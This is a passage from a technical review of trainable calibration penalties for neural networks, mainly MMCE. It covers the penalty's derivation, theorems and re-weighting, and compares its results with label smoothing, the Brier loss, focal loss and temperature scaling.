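Gradient descent needs a penalty that varies smoothly with the network's weights, but ECE jumps whenever a prediction crosses between bins. Suppose a batch contains a wrong prediction at 0.949 and a right one at 0.951, with a bin edge at 0.95. The gaps in the two bins are 0.949 and 0.049, which average to an ECE of 0.499. If the confidence of the wrong prediction rises to 0.951, the model becomes slightly more overconfident, but ECE falls to 0.451 because the two predictions now share a bin and their errors partly cancel.

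ECE has a gradient inside each bin, but the gradient is of little use on a small batch. A hundred predictions spread over 20 bins can leave some bins with only one. The gap between confidence and accuracy in such a bin is the error of that single prediction, so the gradient raises the confidence if the prediction is right and lowers it if it is wrong, as cross-entropy already does.

### Residuals and kernels

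The residual of a prediction is c − r, where r is its confidence and c is its correctness, which is 1 if the prediction is right and 0 if it is wrong. At a confidence of 0.9, a right prediction has a residual of 0.1 and a wrong one has a residual of −0.9. In a calibrated model, the residuals average to zero at every level of confidence. At 0.9, for example, nine in ten predictions are right, and their residuals of 0.1 balance the one of −0.9.

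ECE looks for this balance within bins. MMCE has no bins, and instead compares every pair of predictions, giving more weight to pairs with similar confidence. The weight comes from a kernel, a function that measures how similar two inputs are. Kumar and colleagues used the Laplace kernel with a width of 0.4:

k(r, r′) = exp(−|r − r′| / 0.4)

It equals 1 for two identical confidences, 0.78 for confidences 0.1 apart and 0.08 for confidences 1 apart. For a batch of m predictions, the estimate is

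MMCE² = (1/m²) Σ_i Σ_j (c_i − r_i)(c_j − r_j) k(r_i, r_j)

Two residuals with the same sign have a positive product, which raises the total. Residuals with opposite signs lower it, especially when the two confidences are close. In the bin-edge example, MMCE rises slightly, from 0.450 to 0.451, which is the right direction.

The kernel also limits the cancellation between errors at different confidences. Suppose half of a model's predictions have confidence 0.9 and are right 70% of the time, and the other half have confidence 0.6 and are right 80% of the time. Average confidence and accuracy are both 0.75, so comparing the averages would miss the miscalibration. MMCE is about 0.10, because the kernel gives a weight of only 0.47 to pairs of predictions whose confidences differ by 0.3.

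MMCE gets its name from an equivalent definition. A kernel corresponds to a set of functions f of the confidence r, and MMCE is the maximum mean of (c − r) f(r) over the functions in that set whose size is at most 1. The f that gives this maximum is large and negative where the model is overconfident, and large and positive where it is underconfident. The smooth calibration error S described earlier has the same form but allows a different set of functions. Fujisawa and Futami note that S is at most three times MMCE for the Laplace kernel.

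### The combined loss on a batch of four

The full training loss is

L = cross-entropy + λ × MMCE

where λ sets the strength of the penalty. One discontinuity remains, because c switches between 0 and 1 when another class overtakes the predicted one. Kumar and colleagues treat c as fixed and calculate the gradient through r alone.

If a batch has four predictions, each with confidence 0.99, and one is wrong, three residuals are 0.01 and the fourth is −0.99, so they sum to −0.96. All the confidences are equal, so every kernel value is 1 and the double sum is (−0.96)² = 0.9216. Dividing by 16 and taking the square root gives an MMCE of 0.24, which is the gap between the confidence of 0.99 and the accuracy of 0.75. MMCE always equals this gap when all predictions in a batch have the same confidence.

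The gradient of MMCE with respect to each of the four confidences is about 0.25, so gradient descent on MMCE lowers all of them, including the three for correct predictions. The gradient of cross-entropy, averaged over the batch, is about −0.25 for each of those three. With λ slightly above 1, the penalty outweighs cross-entropy, and the network's confidence in its correct predictions stops growing. One confident mistake in the batch is enough to stop confidence growing in predictions made at a similar level, which a loss that scores each example separately cannot do.

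If all four predictions are right, however, every residual is 0.01 and MMCE is 0.01. The only way to reduce it is to raise the confidences towards 1, so the penalty pushes in the same direction as cross-entropy. Kumar and colleagues acknowledge that MMCE cannot prevent overfitting once training accuracy reaches 100%. That is a serious limitation, because the image classifiers of 2017 reached 100% and kept growing more confident. The penalty has to take effect earlier, while batches still contain mistakes.

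### What the theorems guarantee

Kumar and colleagues proved three results about MMCE. The first is that it equals zero if and only if the model is calibrated, provided the kernel is universal, meaning that its functions can approximate any continuous function arbitrarily closely. The Laplace kernel is universal. If a model is calibrated, the residuals c − r average to zero at each confidence r, so the mean of (c − r) f(r) is zero for every f. If the model is miscalibrated, the residuals average above or below zero in some range of confidence, and a function f that peaks in that range and is zero elsewhere gives a nonzero mean.

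The second result concerns the estimate from a finite sample. With probability above 1 − δ, the estimate from m predictions differs from the true MMCE by less than

√(K/m) × (4 + √(−2 log δ))

where K is the largest value of k(r, r), which is 1 for the Laplace kernel. The error therefore shrinks like 1/√m. Kumar and colleagues credit this fast convergence for reliable estimates from about 100 examples, but the bound is too loose to show that. At 95% probability and a batch of 128 it is 0.57, and bringing it down to 0.01 takes more than 400,000 predictions.

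The batch estimate is also biased upward. Widmann, Lindsten and Zachariah (2019), in *Calibration tests in multi-class classification*, trace the bias of such estimates to the pairs that match a prediction with itself, and give unbiased versions that omit them. For a calibrated model with every confidence at r, the expected value of the squared estimate is r(1 − r)/m, where m is the batch size. At r = 0.9 and a batch of 128, the unsquared estimate for a perfectly calibrated network would typically be about 0.027. This bias is small, but it is more than twice as large for the batches of 25 that Kumar and colleagues used on one of their text datasets.

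The third theorem states that MMCE is at most √K times ECE, where ECE is the exact value without bins. With the Laplace kernel, MMCE never exceeds ECE. A low ECE therefore guarantees a low MMCE, but the reverse, which anyone training on MMCE needs, doesn't hold. For the model that gives 0.51 to events that never happen and 0.49 to events that always do, ECE is 0.51 and MMCE only 0.08. A low MMCE does guarantee a low smooth calibration error. Fujisawa and Futami consider an ordinary L2 penalty a simpler way to control it, though their proof does not cover deep networks.

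### Is MMCE a proper scoring rule?

Kumar and colleagues conclude from the first theorem that MMCE is a proper scoring rule. But a model that predicts the overall class frequencies for every input, and so can reach an ECE of zero, also has an MMCE of zero, the same as a model that reports the true probabilities for each input.

MMCE is therefore proper only in the weak sense that no prediction scores better than the true probabilities. It is not strictly proper, because many other predictions score equally well. It is also not a scoring rule in the usual sense, because it depends on pairs of forecasts, whereas a scoring rule compares each forecast with its own outcome and averages the results. MMCE also does not constrain the probabilities of the classes the model did not predict.

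In practice this does little harm, since nobody trains on MMCE alone. Cross-entropy is strictly proper, and the true probabilities also minimise MMCE, so with unlimited data they are the unique minimum of the sum. This gives MMCE as defined above an advantage over label smoothing, which draws the network away from the true probabilities, but the version that Kumar and colleagues recommend lacks this advantage.

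### The re-weighted version

A network makes fewer mistakes on its training images than on new ones, so training batches contain too few wrong predictions. Kumar and colleagues compensated by giving the wrong predictions in a batch the same total weight as the right ones. If n of the m predictions are right, the re-weighted measure is

MMCE_w² = Σ_(both wrong) r_i r_j k(r_i, r_j) / (m − n)²
 + Σ_(both right) (1 − r_i)(1 − r_j) k(r_i, r_j) / n²
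 − 2 Σ_(i right, j wrong) (1 − r_i) r_j k(r_i, r_j) / (n(m − n))

The paper's text swaps the meanings of m and n, and several later papers repeat the error, but the formula works only with the definitions given here.

When every prediction has the same confidence r, all the kernel values are 1. The first sum has (m − n)² equal terms and comes to r². The second comes to (1 − r)², and the third to −2r(1 − r). Together they make

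MMCE_w² = (r − (1 − r))² = (1 − 2r)²

The penalty no longer depends on accuracy, as long as the batch contains at least one right and one wrong prediction. It is zero at a confidence of 0.5 and grows as confidence rises above that. The batch of four at 0.99 scores 0.98 instead of 0.24. A batch at 0.9 with exactly 90% of its predictions right scores 0.8, even though it is perfectly calibrated.

With a range of confidences, accuracy matters again but the bias remains. Giving right and wrong predictions equal weight amounts to calibrating the network for a world in which it is right half the time. If its overall accuracy is A, and a group of predictions is right with probability a, the re-weighted measure is zero when the confidence r of each group satisfies

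r / (1 − r) = [a / (1 − a)] × [(1 − A) / A]

At an overall accuracy of 90%, the preferred confidences are far too low:

| True probability of being right | Confidence at which the re-weighted penalty is zero |
|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.50 |
| 0.99 | 0.917 |
| 0.999 | 0.991 |

The re-weighted penalty therefore lowers confidence mainly because it is biased, and much less because it detects miscalibration. Cross-entropy on a small training set pushes confidence too high, the penalty pushes it too low, and λ sets the balance, much as α does in label smoothing. Unlike a plain cap on confidence, the penalty still lets confidence approach 1 in groups with almost no training errors, though not in groups with a moderate share of errors.

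Weighting the batch to match validation accuracy, instead of 50%, would address the original concern about too few mistakes and introduce less bias.

### The 2018 experiments

Kumar and colleagues tested re-weighted MMCE on images, text and smartphone sensor readings, choosing λ by cross-validation and measuring ECE with 20 bins. They downloaded public models with their usual regularisation and left the other settings unchanged. These are the ECE values with and without temperature scaling:

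| Dataset and network | Cross-entropy | MMCE | Cross-entropy, scaled | MMCE, scaled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-50 | 4.3% | 1.2% | 0.9% | 1.1% |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-110 | 4.6% | 1.1% | 1.21% | 1.19% |
| CIFAR-10, WideResNet | 4.5% | 1.6% | 1.0% | 1.1% |
| CIFAR-100, ResNet-32 | 19.6% | 6.9% | 2.5% | 1.4% |
| CIFAR-100, WideResNet | 15.0% | 8.9% | 2.5% | 2.3% |
| Birds (200 species), Inception-v3 | 2.6% | 2.3% | 2.0% | 1.4% |
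| 20 Newsgroups, convolutional network | 16.5% | 6.5% | 15.8% | 6.2% |
| IMDB (film reviews), attention network | 4.9% | 0.4% | 1.0% | 0.2% |
| SST (film reviews), tree LSTM | 7.4% | 5.9% | 1.8% | 3.6% |
| Activity recognition, LSTM | 7.6% | 5.9% | 3.8% | 3.7% |

Before temperature scaling, MMCE had a lower ECE than cross-entropy in every row, and usually slightly higher accuracy. But temperature scaling alone gave a lower ECE than MMCE alone in seven of the ten rows. When scaling was applied to both, MMCE had the lower ECE in seven rows, though several of the differences were negligible. The tables don't show variation between runs.

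The largest gap in ECE after scaling is by far the one on 20 Newsgroups, 15.8% for cross-entropy and 6.2% for MMCE. The cross-entropy figure is questionable because Kumar and colleagues report that scaling made that model underconfident, which should not happen when the temperature is fitted on data similar to the test set. They had only 900 validation documents. Scaling also cut the cross-entropy model's log loss from 1.34 to 1.02, close to the unscaled MMCE model's 0.97, so the two models were much closer in quality than their ECE suggests.

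Log loss provides somewhat better evidence for MMCE. Kumar and colleagues reported it for nine of the pairs. Even without scaling, the MMCE networks had a lower log loss than the scaled cross-entropy networks in six pairs, the same in two and a higher one in one. Most of the differences were 0.01 to 0.05. They may reflect a lower refinement error, but Kumar and colleagues did not report log loss for the scaled MMCE networks, which would have tested this directly. Mukhoti and colleagues and Karandikar and colleagues later made broader comparisons that included MMCE.

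A second set of results separates the effect of the re-weighting and adds the entropy penalty, an earlier method that rewards the network for spreading its probabilities more evenly. All values are ECE before scaling:

| Dataset and network | Cross-entropy | MMCE, unweighted | MMCE, re-weighted | Entropy penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-50 | 4.3% | 3.2% | 1.2% | 1.8% |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-110 | 4.6% | 4.1% | 1.1% | 2.1% |
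| CIFAR-10, WideResNet | 4.5% | 3.0% | 1.6% | 2.8% |
| CIFAR-100, WideResNet | 15.0% | 10.4% | 8.9% | 9.3% |
| 20 Newsgroups | 16.5% | 15.8% | 6.5% | 2.3% |
| IMDB | 4.9% | 3.6% | 0.4% | 0.6% |
| Activity recognition | 7.6% | 5.5% | 5.9% | 2.7% |

The unweighted measure, which the theorems describe, lowered ECE by at most a third. In four of the seven rows, most of the improvement came with the re-weighting, which fits the idea that MMCE helps by lowering confidence. In the other three, the unweighted measure accounted for at least half of the improvement, and on activity recognition it did better than the re-weighted one. The entropy penalty, which lowers confidence without measuring calibration, did much better than MMCE on 20 Newsgroups and activity recognition but slightly worse elsewhere.

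Kumar and colleagues also tried a more direct penalty, which uses a kernel to estimate the accuracy at each confidence and penalises the squared gap between that estimate and the confidence. It gave a higher ECE than plain cross-entropy on 20 Newsgroups and on one CIFAR-10 network. They suspected that its gradient made optimisation hard because the estimate divides by a sum of kernel values.

### Predictions above 0.99

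Kumar and colleagues' main objection to temperature scaling and the entropy penalty is that both lower all confidences indiscriminately. A hospital that skips manual checks on very confident predictions wants as many of them as possible, provided they are almost always right. The table gives the share of test examples with confidence above 0.99, followed by the accuracy on those examples:

| Dataset | Cross-entropy | Cross-entropy, scaled | MMCE | Entropy penalty |
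|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-110 | 89% / 97.7% | 40% / 99.6% | 72% / 99.7% | 7% / 97.0% |
| Birds | 55% / 98.7% | 40% / 99.3% | 48% / 99.3% | 37% / 99.0% |
| IMDB | 48% / 98.3% | 12% / 99.5% | 19% / 99.4% | 19% / 99.2% |
| 20 Newsgroups | 61% / 92.1% | 0% | 45% / 96.3% | 7% / 97.1% |

The paper's most impressive result is on CIFAR-10. Out of 10,000 test images, the scaled cross-entropy network classified about 4,000 with confidence above 0.99 and got 17 of them wrong. The MMCE network classified 7,200 with confidence above 0.99 and got 22 wrong.

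A different threshold would probably not close this gap. Before scaling, the cross-entropy network had 8,900 images above 0.99, with 209 errors. Scaling largely preserves the order of the images by confidence, so the network's 7,200 most confident images would contain the 17 errors and probably many of the other 192. MMCE seems to have improved the ranking as well as the scale. On 20 Newsgroups, however, the accuracy of 96.3% is below the 99% that Kumar and colleagues required.

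MMCE is also easy to tune and adds little training time. On 20 Newsgroups, ECE changed gradually around the best weight for the MMCE penalty, but rose steeply on either side of the best weight for the entropy penalty. The number of pairs grows with the square of the batch size, but a batch of 128 has only 16,384 pairs, and each epoch took at most 10% longer. Adding the penalty while fine-tuning a trained model also helped, though less than training with it from the start.

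### Medical images

Medical imaging researchers have since tried MMCE and a simplified version of it. *Improved Trainable Calibration Method for Neural Networks on Medical Imaging Classification* (Liang, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) penalises the absolute difference between average confidence and accuracy in each batch, called DCA. MMCE reduces to DCA when the kernel equals 1 for every pair. A constant kernel is not universal, so DCA is zero for the model described earlier that is overconfident at 0.9 and underconfident at 0.6.

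Liang and colleagues trained new output layers on top of four pre-trained networks for each of four datasets. Average ECE was 10.1% with cross-entropy, 4.3% after temperature scaling and 3.5% with DCA. DCA beat scaling in 13 of the 16 cases, but scaling was clearly better for three of the four networks on DDSM, a set of mammograms. Some of the scaling results look odd. On RSNA, a chest dataset, scaling raised a DenseNet's ECE from 1.0% to 8.1%, which suggests a poor fit or a validation set unlike the test set. They left out MMCE itself, saying that earlier papers had found trainable methods no better than temperature scaling.

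In *Uncertainty aware training to improve deep learning model calibration*, Dawood, Chen and colleagues (2023) tested MMCE on two tasks that used magnetic resonance images of the heart. The first was to predict which of 73 patients would respond to cardiac resynchronisation therapy, a pacemaker treatment. The second was to diagnose coronary artery disease, with 3,205 people in the test set. Training with MMCE reduced ECE from 0.22 to 0.20 on the first task and from 0.52 to 0.47 on the second. Another of their methods, which gives more weight to confident mistakes, reduced ECE to 0.39 on the second task.

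But that method, which gave the lowest ECE, also raised the Brier score from 0.40 to 0.59, so its probabilities were much worse overall. MMCE left the Brier score at 0.40. For the pacemaker patients, MMCE lowered ECE but raised the largest gap in any single bin from 0.73 to 0.95. With so few patients, that figure may depend on a handful of predictions.

A further study by the same group gave larger gains. Dawood, Ruijsink and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Deep Learning Model Calibration for Cardiac Applications using Deterministic Uncertainty Networks*, trained each model ten times:

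| Task | Training | Balanced accuracy | ECE | Overconfidence error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detecting image artefacts | Cross-entropy | 65% | 0.31 | 0.28 |
| Detecting image artefacts | With MMCE | 70% | 0.25 | 0.22 |
| Diagnosing heart disease (ACDC dataset) | Cross-entropy | 74% | 0.18 | 0.08 |
| Diagnosing heart disease (ACDC dataset) | With MMCE | 80% | 0.13 | 0.10 |

Overconfidence error counts only the bins where confidence exceeds accuracy, and weights each gap by the confidence. On ACDC it rose while ECE fell, so the improvement seems to have come from underconfident predictions. Correcting those is less useful in a hospital, where a confident mistake does the most damage. The gains in accuracy also make the fall in ECE harder to interpret. If accuracy rises by five points and confidence stays the same, an overconfident model's ECE falls by about 0.05, which is most of the reduction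 on the artefact task.

Averaging the predictions of the ten cross-entropy networks reduced ECE to 0.20 and 0.15 without changing the loss. Neither cardiac study compared MMCE with temperature scaling, so the studies show that the penalty can help on medical images but not that it is the best choice for them.

### Bayesian training

Bayesian training also averages several networks. It learns a probability distribution over the weights instead of a single set, then samples several sets of weights at test time and averages their predictions. Where their predictions differ, the average is less confident. In theory this gives good calibration, but only if the assumptions about the weights and the data are right, and practical methods approximate the distribution crudely.

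Huang, Park and Simeone (2023), in *Calibration-Aware Bayesian Learning*, added re-weighted MMCE to correct for this. Their loss has three parts:

L = E[cross-entropy + λ × MMCE_w] + β × KL

The expectation is over sampled weights, and KL is the Kullback-Leibler divergence of the learned distribution from a fixed starting distribution, the prior.

They also replaced the two steps that block the gradient. Confidence becomes a weighted average of the class probabilities, dominated by the largest, and correctness falls smoothly from 1 to 0 as the true class drops from first place to second. The gradient can then flow through correctness as well as confidence. On 20 Newsgroups, this smooth version gave an ordinary network a lower ECE than the original penalty did, without affecting accuracy. Combining the penalty with Bayesian training lowered ECE by up to about two more percentage points, and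 the combination also had the lowest ECE on CIFAR-10.

Huang's doctoral thesis, *Foundations of Reliable Inference* (2026), extended the experiments to CIFAR-100 with a WideResNet. An MMCE penalty cut ECE by more than 20% in an ordinary network and by 50% in a Bayesian one, which averaged 20 sampled networks. Raising λ lowered ECE further but gradually reduced accuracy. The larger effect on the Bayesian network suggests that the penalty and the averaging correct partly different errors.

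### Extending the kernel to all classes

Like ECE, MMCE assesses only the confidence in the predicted class. Suppose a model always gives three tumour grades the probabilities 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1, when their true frequencies are 0.5, 0.1 and 0.4. Its confidence of 0.5 matches its accuracy, so MMCE is zero, but the model badly understates the risk of the third grade.

Widmann and colleagues generalised the measure to cover such cases. Their kernel calibration error (KCE) replaces the single residual with a vector, the one-hot label y minus the predicted probabilities p, and its kernel compares whole probability vectors. In the simplest form,

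KCE² = E[ (y − p) · (y′ − p′) k(p, p′) ]

where (p, y) and (p′, y′) are two independent predictions with their labels. With a universal kernel, KCE is zero if and only if the whole probability vector is calibrated. MMCE is the special case that considers only confidence and correctness. For the tumour model, the average residual vector is (0, −0.3, 0.3), and KCE is its length, 0.42.

Widmann and colleagues used KCE to evaluate models, not to train them. They argued that its raw value has no meaningful scale and turned it into a statistical test of whether a model is calibrated. In simulations with 250 predictions over ten classes, the more precise of their tests rejected a calibrated model about as often as it should and usually detected miscalibrated ones. An existing test based on ECE rejected the calibrated model too often. The ECE estimate, calculated here for the whole probability vector,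 became high even for calibrated models as the number of classes grew.

Other researchers have built training penalties that cover every class. In *h-calibration*, Huang, Cao and colleagues survey earlier methods and describe one that uses kernel smoothing to estimate the class frequencies at each predicted probability vector, then adds the difference between those frequencies and the prediction to cross-entropy. This resembles the penalty that failed for Kumar and colleagues, but it applies to all the probabilities instead of only the largest. Another, MDCA, extends the batch-average comparison of Liang and colleagues to all classes. *Enhancing Deep Neural Network Reliability with Refinement and Calibration* (2026) includes both MDCA and the original MMCE among its comparison methods.

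## Does the advantage survive temperature scaling?

Label smoothing, the Brier loss and MMCE all work largely by lowering a network's confidence, and temperature scaling can do that after training with almost no extra computation. The case for changing the loss therefore depends on how much advantage remains after a temperature is fitted to each network separately. Three studies from 2020 and 2021 compared the losses this way on overlapping datasets and reached different conclusions.

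### Five losses on eleven tasks

Mukhoti and colleagues compared all three losses with cross-entropy and with focal loss, the method they were proposing. For an example whose correct class has probability p, focal loss is

L = −(1 − p)^γ log p

With γ = 3, the gradient of focal loss is 13% larger than that of cross-entropy when the model gives the correct class a probability p of 0.2, but only 0.4% as large when p is 0.9. The tables below use a version that sets γ to 5 when p is under 0.2 and to 3 otherwise.

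They trained four networks on each of CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, a ResNet-50 on Tiny-ImageNet, and one text classifier each on 20 Newsgroups and SST, which makes eleven pairs of dataset and network. The smoothing strength was 0.05 and the weight of the MMCE penalty was 2. To choose each temperature, they tried every multiple of 0.1 up to 10 and kept the one with the lowest ECE on validation data. They preferred this to minimising log loss because it made the competing methods stronger. The table shows ECE in per cent before and after scaling for seven of the pairs, with the chosen temperature in brackets:

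| Dataset and network | Cross-entropy | Label smoothing | Brier | MMCE | Focal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100, ResNet-50 | 17.52 / 3.42 (2.1) | 7.81 / 4.01 (1.1) | 6.52 / 3.64 (1.1) | 15.32 / 2.38 (1.8) | 4.50 / 2.00 (1.1) |
| CIFAR-100, DenseNet-121 | 20.98 / 4.27 (2.3) | 12.89 / 7.52 (1.2) | 5.17 / 2.29 (1.1) | 19.13 / 3.06 (2.1) | 3.73 / 1.31 (1.1) |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-50 | 4.35 / 1.35 (2.5) | 2.96 / 1.67 (0.9) | 1.82 / 1.08 (1.1) | 4.56 / 1.19 (2.6) | 1.55 / 0.95 (1.1) |
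| CIFAR-10, WideResNet | 3.23 / 0.92 (2.2) | 4.26 / 1.84 (0.8) | 1.25 / 1.25 (1.0) | 3.29 / 0.86 (2.2) | 1.56 / 0.84 (0.9) |
| Tiny-ImageNet, ResNet-50 | 15.32 / 5.48 (1.4) | 15.23 / 6.51 (0.7) | 4.44 / 4.13 (0.9) | 13.01 / 5.55 (1.3) | 1.76 / 1.76 (1.0) |
| 20 Newsgroups, convolutional network | 17.92 / 2.39 (3.4) | 4.79 / 2.54 (1.1) | 13.58 / 3.22 (2.3) | 15.48 / 6.78 (2.2) | 6.92 / 2.19 (1.5) |
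| SST, tree LSTM | 7.37 / 2.62 (1.8) | 4.84 / 4.11 (1.2) | 9.01 / 2.79 (2.5) | 5.03 / 4.02 (1.5) | 9.19 / 1.83 (0.7) |

Over all eleven pairs, the averages and the number of pairs on which each loss had a lower ECE than cross-entropy are:

| Loss | Average ECE before | Average ECE after | Pairs better than cross-entropy, before | Pairs better than cross-entropy, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 11.8% | 2.7% | – | – |
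| Label smoothing | 6.6% | 3.9% | 10 | 0 |
| Brier | 5.3% | 2.6% | 10 | 4 |
| MMCE | 10.8% | 3.2% | 6 | 5 |
| Focal | 4.0% | 1.7% | 10 | 11 |

Temperature scaling removed most of the calibration error of cross-entropy but much less of the error left by label smoothing. Label smoothing therefore had lower error than cross-entropy on ten of the eleven pairs before scaling, but higher error on all eleven when both were scaled. Anyone with a validation set would also usually have got better calibration by scaling a cross-entropy network than by using one of the alternatives unscaled. Scaled cross-entropy had a lower ECE than unscaled label smoothing and MMCE on all eleven pairs, the unscaled Brier loss on ten, and unscaled focal loss on eight.

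The temperatures show how differently the losses affect confidence. Label smoothing needed values between 0.7 and 1.2, so its average confidence was already about right or too low. MMCE needed almost the same temperatures as cross-entropy, so at this weight the penalty had barely restrained confidence. The Tiny-ImageNet network trained with label smoothing had a temperature of 0.7 and was underconfident by about 15 points, which is odd because the bias built into the softened labels accounts for less than 3.

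Several of the counts rest on small margins. On CIFAR-10, scaled MMCE and scaled cross-entropy never differ by more than 0.33 points, so "5 of 11" is best read as a tie. Mukhoti and colleagues computed confidence intervals by resampling the test images, which leaves out variation between training runs. The temperature grid was also coarser for losses with lower temperatures, because a step of 0.1 changes the logits by about 10% near T = 1 but by only 4% near T = 2.5. This can't explain much of label smoothing's deficit, though, because focal loss had temperatures in the same range and did best.

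### Other measures, and accuracy

Whether the Brier loss beats cross-entropy after temperature scaling depends on the measure. When each bin holds the same number of predictions, the scaled Brier networks had a lower calibration error than the scaled cross-entropy networks on 8 of the 11 pairs, instead of 4. They had a lower log loss on 7. MMCE did better than cross-entropy on 4 pairs by either measure. Label smoothing did better on none by this calibration error and on one by log loss. The temperatures were chosen to minimise ECE, not log loss, so all of these log losses are probably a little higher than they could be.

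Some of the Brier loss's gains are substantial. On CIFAR-100, log loss after scaling was 0.99 against 1.19 for the DenseNet and 0.86 against 0.97 for the WideResNet, with slightly better accuracy in both cases. A temperature can't supply that kind of improvement if the cross-entropy network already has its best one. But the accuracy of the Brier networks was less dependable. These are test errors in per cent:

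| Dataset and network | Cross-entropy | Label smoothing | Brier | MMCE | Focal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100, ResNet-110 | 22.7 | 23.4 | 25.1 | 23.1 | 22.5 |
| CIFAR-100, DenseNet-121 | 24.5 | 24.1 | 23.8 | 24.0 | 22.7 |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-50 | 5.0 | 5.3 | 5.0 | 5.0 | 5.0 |
| Tiny-ImageNet, ResNet-50 | 49.8 | 47.1 | 53.2 | 51.3 | 49.1 |
| 20 Newsgroups | 26.7 | 26.0 | 27.1 | 27.2 | 28.0 |
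| SST | 12.9 | 13.2 | 12.9 | 11.9 | 12.8 |

Label smoothing, the Brier loss and MMCE each had a higher error than cross-entropy on 8 of the 11 pairs, usually by less than half a percentage point. The largest increase was with the Brier loss on Tiny-ImageNet, where the error was 53.2% against 49.8%, probably because the Brier loss trains slowly at first when there are many classes, and this dataset has 200. On the same pair, the Brier loss had a lower ECE than cross-entropy after temperature scaling (4.13% against 5.48%), but its log loss was higher (2.39 against 2.21), so the better-calibrated network gave worse probabilities overall.

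Mukhoti and colleagues also checked whether early stopping could replace a new loss. Their ResNet-50, trained on CIFAR-10 with cross-entropy, had its lowest validation ECE at epoch 151, when its test ECE was 1.69% but its error was 7.3%. Training for all 350 epochs and then applying temperature scaling gave an ECE of 1.35% and an error of 5.0%.

### Label smoothing after two kinds of correction

Wang, Feng and Zhang (2021), in *Rethinking Calibration of Deep Neural Networks*, made the case against training-time remedies more directly. They trained a 32-layer ResNet on three image datasets and a convolutional network on 20 Newsgroups, five times each, with cross-entropy, label smoothing, focal loss and a penalty on the size of the logits. They then corrected every network in two ways, with temperature scaling and with histogram binning, the bin-by-bin correction. Average ECE in per cent was:

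| Dataset | Cross-entropy | Smoothing | Cross-entropy, scaled | Smoothing, scaled | Cross-entropy, binned | Smoothing, binned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN | 3.03 | 1.84 | 0.72 | 1.35 | 0.68 | 0.70 |
| CIFAR-10 | 6.43 | 2.72 | 0.95 | 2.54 | 0.74 | 0.94 |
| CIFAR-100 | 19.53 | 2.27 | 1.35 | 1.37 | 1.27 | 2.01 |
| 20 Newsgroups | 20.82 | 5.85 | 3.11 | 5.22 | 2.52 | 2.67 |

On CIFAR-10, temperature scaling reduced the calibration error of the cross-entropy network from 6.43% to 0.95%, but that of the label-smoothed network only from 2.72% to 2.54%. The standard deviation between runs was below 0.2 points for both scaled networks, so variation between runs doesn't explain the gap. Cross-entropy remained better calibrated after scaling when the researchers varied the amount of validation data, and a small set was enough to fit the temperature well.

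Histogram binning nearly closes the gap on three of the four datasets. Binning can correct a calibration curve of any shape, whereas temperature scaling can only stretch or compress the logits. Much of the smoothed networks' remaining error was therefore of a kind that temperature scaling cannot correct, which agrees with the calculation that no single temperature undoes smoothing. Reliability diagrams for CIFAR-10 likewise show that the smoothed network was still overconfident on its less certain predictions after scaling, even though its average confidence was about right.

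CIFAR-100 is the exception, because the networks tie there after temperature scaling but differ by 0.74 points after binning, which is more than the variation between runs explains. This result is consistent with Wang and colleagues' summary that cross-entropy wins in most cases, but an explanation based only on shape doesn't account for it.

Their procedure also put smoothing at a disadvantage after temperature scaling. For each dataset, they picked the strength between 0.01 and 0.09 that gave the lowest ECE on the test data *before* any correction. This makes the unscaled results look better than they should. It also selects the strength whose bias best cancels the network's overconfidence, which is a poor criterion if the network will be temperature-scaled afterwards. Weaker smoothing would probably have done better after scaling, since they found that the lowest ECE achievable with any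 temperature rose as smoothing got stronger.

*Sample Margin-Aware Recalibration of Temperature Scaling* (2025) introduces SMART, a more flexible correction that adapts the temperature to each example. The paper reports that SMART consistently reduced ECE for networks trained with label smoothing, the Brier loss, MMCE and focal loss. On ImageNet, a vision transformer had an ECE of 5.6% without correction, 10.8% when trained with the all-class penalty MDCA, and 0.5% with SMART.

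### Does smoothing erase which examples are hard?

Wang and colleagues argue that label smoothing destroys information about which examples are hard, and that no later correction can restore it. Networks tend to learn easy examples early in training and hard ones late. Smoothing stops confidence on the easy examples from rising further, so confidence on the hard ones catches up, and by the end of training the network is about equally confident on both.

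Two experiments support this. One measured, after every epoch, the lowest ECE that any temperature could give on the test set itself, so that an unrepresentative validation set could not distort the result. With label smoothing, this lowest ECE fell at first and then rose. The rise began around epoch 10 on SVHN and CIFAR-10, and at the tenfold drop in learning rate on CIFAR-100 and 20 Newsgroups. Stronger smoothing made the rise earlier and steeper.

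In the other, they estimated each training image's difficulty by the epoch after which the network always classified it correctly. They then plotted each image's largest logit, grouped by that epoch. The logits covered a wide range under cross-entropy, with the groups partly separate, but fell in a narrow band under smoothing, with the groups on top of one another.

Neither experiment measures information directly, and ECE doesn't measure it at all. The narrow band of logits is weak evidence of lost information on its own, because dividing all logits by ten also narrows their range but loses no information. The overlap between the groups is better evidence, but it was observed on training images, and Müller and colleagues had found that smoothed networks spread new images out much more than the images they trained on.

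Log loss after scaling is a fairer test because lost information raises it. Bias from the softened labels can also raise it, but by at most −ln 0.95, or 0.051, at α = 0.05. In Mukhoti and colleagues' results, log loss after scaling is 0.059 to 0.251 higher with label smoothing than with cross-entropy on all eight CIFAR pairs. The bias therefore can't explain the whole gap, and the rest comes from lost information or a further distortion.

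Horowitz and Gal tuned the smoothing strength on log loss and found gaps of only 0.015 to 0.046 on their five image pairs, which the bias alone could produce. Smoothing may well erase information about difficulty, but the results of the more carefully tuned experiments can be explained without assuming that it does.

### A loss that encourages overconfidence

If restraining confidence makes a network harder to correct, encouraging it might help. Wang and colleagues tested this with an inverse focal loss:

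L = −(1 + p)^γ log p

With γ = 1, the inverse focal loss nearly doubles the cross-entropy gradient at p = 0.99 and leaves it almost unchanged at p = 0.01. As expected, networks trained with it were usually more overconfident than those trained with cross-entropy. After both were temperature scaled, the inverse-loss networks were better calibrated on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. On SVHN, cross-entropy did well, and on 20 Newsgroups the best loss was ordinary focal loss with γ = 1. With histogram binning in place of temperature scaling, the inverse loss helped on CIFAR-100 but was worse than cross-entropy on CIFAR-10 and SVHN. The best training loss therefore depends on both the data and the correction applied afterward.

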